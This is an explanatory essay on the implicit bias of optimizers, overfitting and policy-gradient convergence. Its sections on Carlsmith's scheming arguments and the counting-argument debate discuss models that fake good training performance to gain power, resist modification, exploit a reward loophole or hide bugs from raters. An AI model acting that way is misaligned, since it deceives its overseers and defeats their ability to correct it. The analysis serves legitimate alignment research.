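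Both final networks make identical predictions because the product of the weights is 1 in each, so a difference in flatness needn't change behavior. In a larger network, minima with different curvature can also give different predictions on new inputs, so the step size may affect how the trained network behaves. But we can't assume that the flatter minimum gives the behavior the designers want.

### The optimizer changes the solution

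Developers of large models rarely use plain gradient descent. Many use Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small and large gradients move by similar amounts. Soudry and colleagues warned that their result was specific to gradient descent and would change with Adam.

We can turn the earlier example into a classification problem by giving the input (1, 2) a positive label. From (0, 0), gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 2), while Adam moves both weights equally, in the direction (1, 1). Both classify the training example correctly and can bring the loss as close to zero as we like. On the new input (3, −2), the classifier trained with gradient descent gives a negative score (proportional to 3 − 4) and the one trained with Adam gives a positive score (proportional to 3 − 2), so they give opposite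 labels.

In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved a general version for networks like those of Lyu and Li but with smooth units. If the learning rate (step size) shrinks quickly enough and the direction of the weights settles, Adam tends toward solutions with a large margin relative to the largest single weight. Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a table, tends toward a large margin relative to the most that any layer can stretch its input.

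In a second paper, *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) found that Adam's bias also depends on the learning-rate schedule. For a three-layer network, their earlier conclusion holds if the learning rate falls by more than about ten-thousandfold over the first million steps. If it falls by less than about tenfold, or stays constant, Adam no longer maximizes any fixed kind of margin. The loss then shrinks so fast that the large early gradients dominate Adam's running averages. The relative step sizes of the weights then stay fixed at values that depend on those gradients, and therefore on the starting weights. In very small networks, Gronich and Vardi could move the final direction continuously just by changing the starting weights.

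They also trained three-layer networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. As the theory predicts, the margin relative to the largest weight was biggest with the fastest-shrinking learning rate and smallest with nearly constant ones. But these runs continued to a loss of 10^-20, far lower than developers normally go.

Even a constant that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero can change which solution training finds. An ideal version of Muon adjusts each update so that it stretches equally in every direction it acts on. In practice, Muon divides the update by its size plus a constant of about 10^-7, then approximates the ideal adjustment with five rounds of a fast calculation. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that in linear classification this practical version ends up with the same maximum-margin direction as plain gradient descent. This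 is because the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant as the loss approaches zero, which makes the update nearly proportional to the gradient. In a small test problem, gradient descent makes one weight twice as large as another, while ideal Muon makes them equal. Practical Muon approached the ratio of 2, and did so sooner when the constant was larger. With a constant as small as 10^-7, a real training run may well stop before Muon gets close to gradient descent's solution.

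For linear regression started from zero, training ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm. Vardi and Shamir proved that for even a single ReLU unit with the squared error, there is no useful formula that scores every setting of the weights so that training always ends at the zero-loss solution with the lowest score. In one of their examples, the smallest zero-loss weights are (5, −1, 0), but gradient descent ends with a third weight of about −0.04, −0.11 or −0.21, depending on the size of one training input. The target for that input is 0, and early in training the unit's output for it is too high, so training lowers the third weight. Once the unit becomes inactive on that input, nothing moves the third weight back.

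The unit's final weights are still far from arbitrary, since their norm is at most twice the smallest possible. For Adam with a constant or slowly shrinking learning rate, *Watch Your Step* rules out any such formula in the narrowest deep linear networks, and any convex (bowl-shaped) formula in wider networks. We therefore can't predict what a network will do just from knowing that it has zero loss and small weights.

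### Small weights and the red door

A solution with small weights or a wide margin often works well on new data from the same source. Theorems guarantee this for linear models under suitable conditions. But the designers may care about situations where solutions that fit the training data equally well behave differently, and there the bias toward small weights or wide margins can favor the wrong solution.

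Suppose the maze agent scores each object with a weighted sum of two numbers, how door-like it is and how red it is. All the training doors are red, and redness is the stronger signal, so each door has the input (1, 3) and a target score of 1. The designers want the weights (1, 0), which fit the training data perfectly and ignore color. Gradient descent from zero finds (0.1, 0.3) instead, because its norm is less than a third as large. A blue door then scores 0.1 and a red chair scores 0.9.

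The result depends on how strongly the input expresses each feature, which has nothing to do with what the designers intended. A bias toward few nonzero weights would be worse, because it would put all the weight on redness.

A good starting point helps a lot. If earlier training had left the weights at (0.8, 0), gradient descent would end at (0.82, 0.06), and a blue door would score 0.82 and a red chair 0.18. If the weights were already (1, 0), they wouldn't change. Local search tends to preserve whatever the training data don't contradict, so the order of training matters. It would also preserve an unwanted preference that never raised the loss.

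### Could the nearest solution be a schemer?

Local search therefore doesn't have to be reassuring. It could even favor a dangerous solution, if that solution were the closest one. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a part of *Scheming AIs*, sets out an argument of this kind. A schemer is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The argument, which Carlsmith calls the "nearest max-reward goal" story, has four steps:

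1. By the time a model understands that it is in training, its goal probably earns less than the highest reward its abilities allow.
2. By then the model knows enough about the world and its own training to see how scheming would work.
3. The easiest way for SGD to raise its reward to the maximum is to give it a goal that motivates scheming.
4. So SGD turns it into a schemer.

The main reason to believe step 3 is that almost any large-scale, long-term goal gives a model a reason to score well now and avoid modification. If such goals are common, one of them is probably close to whatever goal the model already has. For example, a model whose goal is to get gold coins during the current task might acquire such a goal just by losing the time limit.

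SGD has to make that change in small steps, though, and each step has to increase the reward. Suppose the model would have to care about the next 100 tasks before it had a reason to score well to gain later influence. Then caring about two tasks instead of one wouldn't increase the reward, so the gradient wouldn't point that way. But if a slightly longer horizon made the model try slightly harder, every small step would increase the reward. Carlsmith considers the need for such steps a fairly strong objection but doesn't rule out a gradual path, since a large network has so many directions to move in.

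Harmless goals may also be close. A model that learned to collect round gold things, when its trainers wanted gold coins, needs only a small correction, and training has rewarded something near the intended goal from the start. Carlsmith replies that we should compare the harmless goals with all the schemer-like goals together, not with each one separately. If Bob has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of home, the nearest is probably Chinese, even if no particular Chinese restaurant is especially close.

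If all 110 restaurants are scattered at random, the chance that the nearest is Chinese is 91%. But if the Chinese restaurants are all on one randomly placed block, the chance is only about 9%, because the block is just one of eleven random locations. Carlsmith notes that schemer-like goals may cluster in this way. They all require the model to care about the more distant future, and if it starts out caring only about the current task, that change might be hard to make. Similarly, infinitely many of the two-weight model's zero-loss solutions make absurd predictions on (1, 0), but their number doesn't make training more likely to find them.

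The argument also assumes that SGD can replace a model's goal without changing the rest of the model. A real network may be more like a set of entangled habits that all concern the task at hand. Redirecting all of them toward long-term power would then take much more change than making them better suited to the task. Carlsmith thinks this gives harmless goals a more significant advantage.

The results on implicit bias don't settle the matter. Gradient descent finds the nearest solution in a linear model, but not always with a single ReLU unit, and Adam corresponds to a different measure of distance. More importantly, these theorems are about distances between weights, and nobody knows how far apart two goals are in the weights of a large network. Carlsmith reports "some substantive additional worry" about schemers. I think the argument shows that local search could lead to scheming, but gives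 little reason to think this is the likely outcome.

It also needs quite strong optimization. If training stopped while the model's reward was still slightly below the maximum, the model could keep its original goal. And if the model already had a harmless goal that earned the maximum reward before it understood its situation, SGD could not increase the reward by changing that goal. Developers could aim for this by shaping the model's goals early. They may not have long, because a model that has learned to predict huge amounts of text may already be close to understanding its situation when they begin.

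## Does fitting the training data exactly lead to extreme behavior?

Large networks can reach zero training loss, so it matters whether reaching that optimum is itself harmful. In the water example, maximizing the factory's output left the river dry. Statisticians long expected minimizing training loss to be similarly extreme, because they thought a model that fit every example exactly, including errors in the data, would behave wildly on other inputs.

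Suppose the right answer is 0 for every input, and we have labels for the whole numbers from 0 to 10, all correct except the label at 5, which is 1. Only one polynomial of degree 10 or lower passes through all eleven points. Its value is 4.9 at x = 0.5 and −462 at x = 11, so one mistake in the middle causes much larger errors near the edges of the data and beyond them.

Joining the same points with straight lines also gives zero training loss, but those predictions are wrong only between 4 and 6, and never by more than 1. The harm from an exact fit therefore depends on how the model fills the gaps between its examples. The usual textbook advice left this out. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes one textbook's warning that any model with zero training error will "typically generalize poorly".

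### Double descent

Belkin's group trained classifiers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They used a simple network whose first layer stays at random values, so training only sets the weights on N random features. For small N, the error on new images follows the textbook curve. It falls as extra features capture real patterns, then rises as the model starts fitting chance patterns in the sample. The error peaks at N = 10,000, where the model has just enough features to fit its training data exactly, and it classifies no better than guessing. With more features, the error falls again and ends up lower than before the peak.

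This shape is called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that physicists had described it about three decades earlier and that ordinary linear models show it too.

At the peak, essentially only one solution fits the data, and its weights are enormous. Past the peak, many solutions fit, and Belkin's group always used the one with the smallest norm, which tends to be smooth. In a test with ten data points, the norm (adjusted for the number of features) fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000. Extra features help because the smallest-norm solution is then chosen from a larger set.

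The group found a similar curve for random forests, which average many decision trees, and for two-layer networks trained by SGD. With 4,000 digits and ten outputs per digit, a network has 40,000 values to match, and the curve peaked at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units. Below that size, SGD often got stuck at poor solutions that depended on the starting weights, so the researchers started each network in that range from the trained weights of a smaller one. When they used random starting weights throughout, the results varied more, but double descent was still visible.

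In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same pattern in modern networks. They gave 15% of the images in a set of small training photographs a wrong label, then trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different widths. As the network got wider, test error fell, rose to a peak where the network could barely fit the training data, and fell again. The wrong labels made the peak larger, but test error also peaked without them on a harder set of photographs with 100 classes.

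"Deep Double Descent" explains where test error peaks in terms of effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. The peak comes where this number is about equal to the number of training examples. Longer training raises this number, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run, with test error falling, rising and falling again. Adding data moves the peak toward larger models, which is why some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

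Stopping early is not always the milder option, because a large network that stops training when it has only just fitted its data can predict worse than one that trains for much longer.

The group's blog post about the work returns to polynomials, fitting them to noisy points from a cubic curve. A polynomial with just enough freedom to fit every point matches the true curve terribly, but one of degree 1,000 fitted by gradient descent stays close to it. A reader noticed that this result depends on how one scales the polynomials' building blocks. In the original version the low-degree pieces were larger, which biased gradient descent toward them, much as the maze agent was biased toward redness. After the reader's rescaling, the high-degree fit got worse, but it was still a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes at the noisy points, whereas the polynomial with just enough freedom was bad nearly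 everywhere.

### Where the noise goes

Those narrow spikes may explain how a model can fit wrong labels and still predict well. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows exactly when this happens for the smallest-norm solution in linear regression.

Suppose one training label is too high by 1, and each input has 100 features that are randomly +1 or −1 and have nothing to do with the answer. The smallest change that fits the bad label moves each of the 100 weights by 0.01, up or down according to the feature's sign. On that training input, the changes add up to 1. On a new input, the signs are different, so most of the changes cancel and the typical error is only about 0.1. With 10,000 such features, the typical error would be about 0.01.

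Real features are not all the same size, so Bartlett's group needed a way to count how many useless ones there are. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the inputs along different directions, from largest to smallest. After setting aside the first k directions, there are two "effective ranks" for the rest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

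If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both are simply the number of directions. If a few are much larger than the others, both are smaller. Now let n be the number of examples and k* the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise raises the expected squared error by

noise variance × (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The second is the error that noise fitted in the unimportant directions adds to predictions.

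For example, a problem might have 1,000 training examples, 10 important directions with variance 1, and 100,000 unimportant ones with variance 0.0001. Then k* is 10 and R is 100,000, so each term is 0.01. The model fits every wrong label, yet only about 2% of the noise variance shows up in its predictions. With 2,000 unimportant directions instead of 100,000, the second term alone would be 0.5.

The total variance, measured by r₀, must also be small compared with n, or the model loses the real pattern as well. In the example r₀ is 20, which is small enough. Many kinds of data satisfy all these conditions when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. If the number of directions is infinite and fixed, benign overfitting is rare because the variances have to shrink at almost exactly one particular rate.

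Bartlett's group say that the theorem does not directly apply to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost linearly, because it assumes the inputs are built from independent components.

### Real networks are usually in between

If overfitting were benign in practice, the harm from wrong labels would disappear as the training set grew. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, found that it usually doesn't. They sort training methods by what happens to test error with unlimited data:

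| Type of overfitting | Test error with unlimited data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Reaches the lowest possible value | Averaging nearby labels in a way that leaves very narrow spikes |
| Tempered | Stays above that value but beats guessing | Joining the points with straight lines |
| Catastrophic | No better than guessing, or unlimited | One polynomial through all the points |

The straight-line method shows why more data may not help. One wrong label among eleven points gave an average error of 0.1. With 1,001 points and 100 wrong labels, the average error is still 0.1, because each bad stretch is a hundred times narrower but there are a hundred times as many.

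Mallinar's group trained a large image classifier to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the labels. When the classifier fitted all its training data, its test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and larger training sets did not remove the harm. On digits, a network that saw each example once was benign, while an identical network trained until it fitted every example was tempered. These findings don't contradict Bartlett's theorem, because most proofs of benign overfitting assume that the data have more dimensions than there are examples, whereas Mallinar's group kept the task fixed and added examples.

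Newer work is mixed. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) compares several methods that fit noisy data exactly. Overfitting was benign in random forests and tempered in single decision trees. It was also tempered in a small neural network, but the harm grew as the number of examples rose from 256 to 4,096. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) proposes that large, competitive image classifiers gain nothing from stopping early, even with many wrong labels, although theory for shallow networks predicts a benefit. This makes it doubtful that the digit result holds generally, but it doesn't directly conflict with Mallinar's results on large networks, because a network can be tempered and still be at its best at the end of training.

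The strength of the real pattern also matters. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) proves that when the pattern is weak compared with the noise, gradient descent on a two-layer network tends to memorize the noise, and its test error stays above a fixed level. Adding random label errors during training prevents this, because the network can't memorize any particular set of them. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers that learn from labelled examples in their input. With 40% of those labels flipped, a transformer could repeat the wrong labels and still classify new cases perfectly, unless the two classes were too close together.

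So reaching the global minimum of training loss usually does limited harm, at least on data like the training data. These experiments are more relevant to fine-tuning on small datasets than to pretraining, which ends well above zero loss.

### Are there more schemers than honest models?

The old expectation about overfitting also figures in a dispute about scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith sets out a "counting argument" that doesn't depend on the path SGD takes. On this argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the current task, from making paperclips to making scientific discoveries. There are thus, in some sense, "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect SGD to find a schemer.

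Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same logic predicts that neural networks never generalize. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes their argument at length. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the training problems. Trained networks do solve new problems, but a function picked at random from these would get only about one new problem in 20,000 right. The chance that it would get even half of them right is around 1 in 10^185,000,000.

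Belrose and Pope conclude that one can't use a count of functions to predict what SGD will find. One reason is that different functions correspond to very different numbers of weight settings. For example, a tiny network that outputs a × b × x, where a and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, can compute only the functions x, −x and 0. Five of the nine weight settings give 0, two give x and two give −x.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) imagine picking a network completely at random from all the weight settings that fit the training data. Nobody could train a network this way, but they prove that the result would usually generalize, provided a much smaller network could also explain the data and there are enough examples. A large network can contain the small one in a vast number of ways, because many of its spare weights can vary without changing the output. The settings that generalize therefore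 take up far more of the weight space than those that don't. This means a randomly chosen setting can be likely to generalize even when most of the functions that fit the data would not.

Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said his own arguments had always been about weight settings, or about a prior that favors short computer programs. Turner doubted this. Hubinger had also agreed that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to make an argument about weight settings work, and Turner thinks the prior over programs has even less to do with neural networks than a count of functions does. Turner thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate what volume of weight settings leads to scheming.

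Carlsmith defended a weaker version, which he admits isn't rigorous. He argues that if we know little about which goals SGD favors, and many kinds of goal lead to scheming, we should take scheming seriously. He compares this to guessing that Bob had dinner at a Chinese restaurant because his city has a thousand of them and only a hundred Mexican ones. If we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, we shouldn't change our guess about dinner much. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had tried training large networks, and that being wrong about it doesn't settle the question of scheming.

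To apply this lesson to schemers, Carlsmith says, we need to identify a property that SGD selects for and that generalizing networks have but schemers lack. Consistency between training and test data isn't such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity might not be either, since a schemer's goal could be simpler than an honest model's. Carlsmith adds that real evidence about what SGD selects for would quickly outweigh any counting argument.

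Carlsmith is right that the addition example doesn't count against scheming directly. Ordinary testing exposes a network that memorizes, because it gets new addition problems wrong, but a schemer would get them right to look good. SGD's success at finding networks that do well on familiar kinds of problems doesn't show which of two such networks it will find. But the example removes most of the support that counting alone could give for expecting scheming. The same caution applies to other arguments that treat a trained system's goal as a random draw, including the one by Krakovna and Kramar.

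### What low test error leaves out

The results above measure average error on new examples from the same source as the training data, so they don't show that reaching the optimum in training is safe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists alignment and changes in the data among the problems that raise questions beyond the standard theory of how networks fit and generalize.

In the linear example, the noise did little harm because it was in directions where the inputs hardly vary. If the variance in those directions is 100 times as large in a new setting, the error from that noise is also 100 times as large, so the second term grows from 0.01 to 1, about as much as the original noise. No test on the old data would have revealed the problem. The maze agent trained only on red doors has a similar weakness even without noise.

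Someone might also choose inputs to trigger the errors. An input whose 100 useless features all match those of the mislabelled example produces the full error of 1 again, though a random input almost never would. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that theoretical guarantees against such attacks are still an open problem for transformers in general.

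Rare situations are a problem even if the source of the data never changes. The imitating car, for example, could hit a rare hazard half the time it appears and still have almost the lowest possible loss. A low average loss is reassuring for a photo classifier, whose mistakes are all roughly equally serious, but much less so for a system that could do irreversible damage with one action.

The theory also treats wrong labels as noise, which cancels out because it has no consistent direction. Bartlett's group define the ideal model as the one that best predicts the labels, so if the labels are consistently wrong, the ideal model is wrong in the same way. Madhow and Wang do allow an adversary to choose which labels to corrupt, but their guarantee weakens in proportion to the share of corrupted labels times the width of the network, so it rules out nothing when 1% of labels are corrupted and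 the width is 1,000.

Cotra's raters scored a report that hid a bug 2 points higher than an honest one. If their scores also varied by a point at random, a model could fit that variation with little harm. But the extra 2 points are a consistent pattern, and a model that better predicts the raters' scores on new reports will have learned that pattern better.

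## Can reinforcement learning reach the optimum of its reward?

Cotra's Alex has to hide a bug before the raters can reward it for doing so, unlike a model that only predicts the raters' scores.

In supervised learning, every example comes with an answer, and the gradient points toward that answer even if the network gives it almost no probability. In reinforcement learning, the agent gets a score for what it did but no information about what would have scored higher.

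The best possible score is also usually unknown. Training loss has a floor of zero, but a reward of 1 per maze could be the maximum or half of it. If the software mistakenly counts every crossing of the threshold, an agent could earn more by crossing repeatedly, but developers who haven't noticed the mistake would think an agent that earns 1 point in every maze is perfect. When the reward curve goes flat, developers can tell that training has slowed down, but they can't tell whether the agent has reached the maximum.

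The training data also change as an agent learns, because the agent produces them by acting. Each update changes the policy, which changes the rewards the agent collects, which changes the next update. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) traces some failures to this feedback. If an agent stops trying an action too early, it no longer collects the evidence that could lead it to try the action again. A classifier, by contrast, keeps training on a photograph it gets wrong, because the photograph stays in the training set.

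### A loophole that pays twice as much

Suppose the maze agent has two options at the door. It can walk through and stop, which earns 1 point, or it can walk through and step back, which earns 2 points in total because the faulty software counts the step back as a second crossing. If the agent uses this loophole with probability p, its average reward is 1 + p, so the best policy has p = 1.

A softmax policy stores one adjustable number for each action and makes the action with the higher number more likely. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient for each number. It is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward:

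loophole: p × (2 − (1 + p)) = p(1 − p)

usual action: (1 − p) × (1 − (1 + p)) = −p(1 − p)

The gap between the two numbers therefore grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p). Each unit of growth in the gap raises p by about p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

Here t is the number of steps times the step size, so with a step size of 0.1, one unit of time is ten steps.

The square of p makes rare actions very slow to learn. One factor of p arises because the agent rarely takes the action, and the other because a softmax probability near zero barely changes when its inputs change. While p is small, 1/p falls by about 2 per unit of time, so the agent takes roughly 1/(2p) time units, where p is the starting probability, to begin choosing the loophole most of the time. That is 5 time units if p starts at 0.1 and 500,000 if it starts at 0.000001.

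For comparison, suppose someone labelled the loophole as the correct answer and trained the same policy with the usual loss for classifiers. The gap would then grow at a rate of 2(1 − p), which is fastest when p is near zero. The exact times for p to reach 50% are:

| Starting probability | Reinforcement learning | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |
| 0.000001 | 500,013 | 7.4 |

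This example has no local maximum. The gradient always favors the loophole, but for most of the run nobody would notice. Starting from one in a million, p is still only about 5 in a million after 400,000 time units. Once p reaches 1%, it needs only about 54 more time units to reach 50%. Developers who stopped at 400,000 would see an agent that had earned almost exactly 1 point per maze throughout training.

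The calculation also overstates how easily reinforcement learning finds the loophole, because the exact gradient takes both actions into account at every step. A real agent learns only from the actions it samples. If p is one in a million, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 attempts won't include the loophole, and then no reward can reinforce it. Even if the agent finds the loophole once, the simple update from Turner's trash robot, with a step size of 0.1, raises the loophole's probability by only about half, to 1.5 in a million.

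### Guaranteed to arrive, but not soon

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients eventually converges to the best policy, even though the reward landscape is not a simple hill. The proof applies to policies that store a separate number for every action in every state, where a state is a situation the agent can be in.

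The result from Agarwal's group requires training to cover every state. If the maze agent never enters the east wing during training, its behavior there doesn't affect its reward, so the gradient for that behavior is zero and the agent may do anything when it later gets there. Agarwal's group also proved that ordinary gradient methods can't avoid this dependence.

Reaching the optimum can also take a long time. Mei and Xiao's group proved that the shortfall from the best reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the constant factor depends on how small the best action's probability gets during training. In their example, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If their starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If the best action instead starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%, getting that close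 takes more than 7,000 steps. Both actions beat the average reward at first, but the second-best has a gradient over four times as large because the agent takes it more often. It soon dominates, and by then the best action is rare and only slightly better than average, so its probability grows slowly.

The delays can compound when a task has many states in sequence. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) construct a chain of states with at most three actions each. The agent can't learn what to do in one state until it has learned what to do in earlier ones, and the time needed is raised to roughly the power of 1.5 every two states. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. This happens even with exact gradients, good coverage of states and a starting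 policy that gives every action equal probability, so sampling noise and a bad starting policy don't explain the delay. Li's group designed the chain to be difficult, and it doesn't show that ordinary tasks take this long.

Natural policy gradient, a relative of PPO, avoids this problem by correcting for the way softmax flattens out near zero. In the maze example, it widens the gap at a constant rate of 1, so a loophole that starts with a probability of one in a million takes over in about 14 time units instead of 500,000.

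That speed depends on exact gradients. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proved that when the agent learns from its own samples, natural policy gradient can settle permanently on a worse action. For the maze agent with p = 0.1 and a step size of 1, each normal walk through the door makes that choice much more likely, so the loophole's probability falls from 10% to 3.5%, then to 1.3%, and keeps falling. The chance that the agent never tries the loophole, however long training lasts, is about 85%. Plain softmax policy gradient does converge to the best action in this simple setting, but slowly. The paper also shows that the trade-off is general: a method that learns only from its own samples, with no outside information, can't both converge faster than 1/t and be certain of reaching the optimum.

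Developers can make an agent explore more, for instance by adding a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus speeds up learning but also changes which policy is optimal. In the maze example, a bonus with weight 0.5 would make the optimal policy use the loophole 88% of the time instead of always. All these theorems also concern tables of separate numbers, so they leave out the side effects of generalization that Sourbut pointed to.

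### What pretraining changes

Pretraining makes a language model favor some actions over others before reinforcement learning begins. For a random network that chooses among 100,000 tokens, the probability of any particular ten-token answer is about 10^-50, so no feasible amount of sampling would find it. A pretrained model might give the same answer a probability of 1%.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures this advantage by "coverage", the largest ratio of the ideal policy's probability of giving an answer to the pretrained model's. If the ideal policy always gives an answer that the pretrained model produces once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio is 1,000. Common training methods explore passively, sampling from the current model and relying on chance to produce a high reward. Deliberate exploration can greatly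 reduce the number of answers that need scoring. But for a simplified kind of language model, the paper proves that the computing time of any algorithm in its framework grows at least in proportion to this ratio, up to a limit set by how closely training ties the model to its starting point.

So pretraining largely determines which strategies reinforcement learning can find, including ones nobody wants.

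### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning does more than bring out what a model can already do. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and give it a reward of 1 or 0.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%, so a large k reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

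The trained models were better at k = 1, but the untrained ones overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue's group read the solutions to 25 problems that the untrained model rarely got right, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The untrained model was also already quite likely to write the solutions that the trained models gave. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its score at every k.

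These experiments also show how far reinforcement learning can fall short of the maximum reward, which is known here. Each of the 2,000 training problems in one run had a right answer, and a model with billions of weights could have memorized them all. Training raised the model's success rate on those problems from 26.1% to 42.5%. Longer training might have raised it further, but image classifiers routinely fit far larger training sets perfectly.

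ProRL, a 2025 project, reached a more optimistic conclusion after training a small model for much longer and taking steps to keep its answers varied. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model made lasting gains on some difficult coding problems and unfamiliar tasks but leveled off on others.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, then checked ProRL's models question by question, in some cases with thousands of attempts each. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the original model never did, but failed on 175 that the original solved. Some apparent breakthroughs were gains in reliability. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first version succeeded 96% of the time on a single attempt and the original only 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every problem. On three other tasks, though, the first version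 kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown.

### The evidence from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model's pass@256 can fall even when it has learned something new. Training typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts already, so more training on it can't raise pass@256. But it can make the model's answers less varied, so that the model stops solving other problems it used to solve occasionally. This barely lowers the reward. When the success rate on a problem drops from 0.5% to zero, the reward falls by 0.005 points, while a rise from 40% to 90% on another problem adds 0.5.

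Chen's group tracked problems that a model with 7 billion weights had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary training, the model learned to solve some of them but stopped solving a larger number of others. When the group updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above its original level on difficult benchmarks. The model may already have had a very small chance of solving the problems it gained, since a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256.

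In that experiment, wrong answers received a penalty even when there were no right ones to compare them with. Many popular methods instead subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If all eight answers score 0, the average is also 0, so the problem contributes nothing to the reward gradient. To get around this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first trained models on a few solutions from a teacher, 20 problems in each of three rounds, and then used reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied strategies that the models rarely tried, and reinforcement learning then trained the models to use them reliably.

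Reinforcement learning may be more able to teach a model to solve new problems when the tasks have several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved 5 that the original had failed in 64 attempts, and failed 1 that the original had solved. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without the tool, the trained model gained 3 and lost 3.

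*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that longer tasks could differ because training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build chains of reasoning it didn't produce before. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It will complete the whole task about 6 times in a million. If practice on shorter tasks raises each step to 90%, it will complete the whole task 35% of the time, even though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

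The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. That may matter for understanding reasoning, but much less for predicting what a model will do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and may produce new behavior near the edge of its abilities. The experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't establish a limit for the largest models.

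### How much this helps the critics

Premise 3 of the critics' charge, that training ends far enough from the best option to change the system's behavior, is much more plausible for reward than for the training loss of a large classifier. The usual reason is that the agent never tries the right actions, which is a different problem from the one in the picture of two valleys. An agent can miss the best policy this way even if every training update increases its reward.

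How much protection this gives depends on how rare a harmful strategy is. Over 10 million attempts, an action with a probability of one in 100,000 will turn up about 100 times, while one with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never appear. Critics can reasonably say that training won't directly reward strategies that rare. But pretraining may already have made a strategy more common, and rewards for milder versions of it or for similar behavior on other tasks may do the same. titotal's valley blocks the route to a takeover through milder versions, but not the other two.

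The agent Byrnes described avoids experiences that would change what it wants, so it could also stay below the maximum reward, but few people would think that makes it safe.

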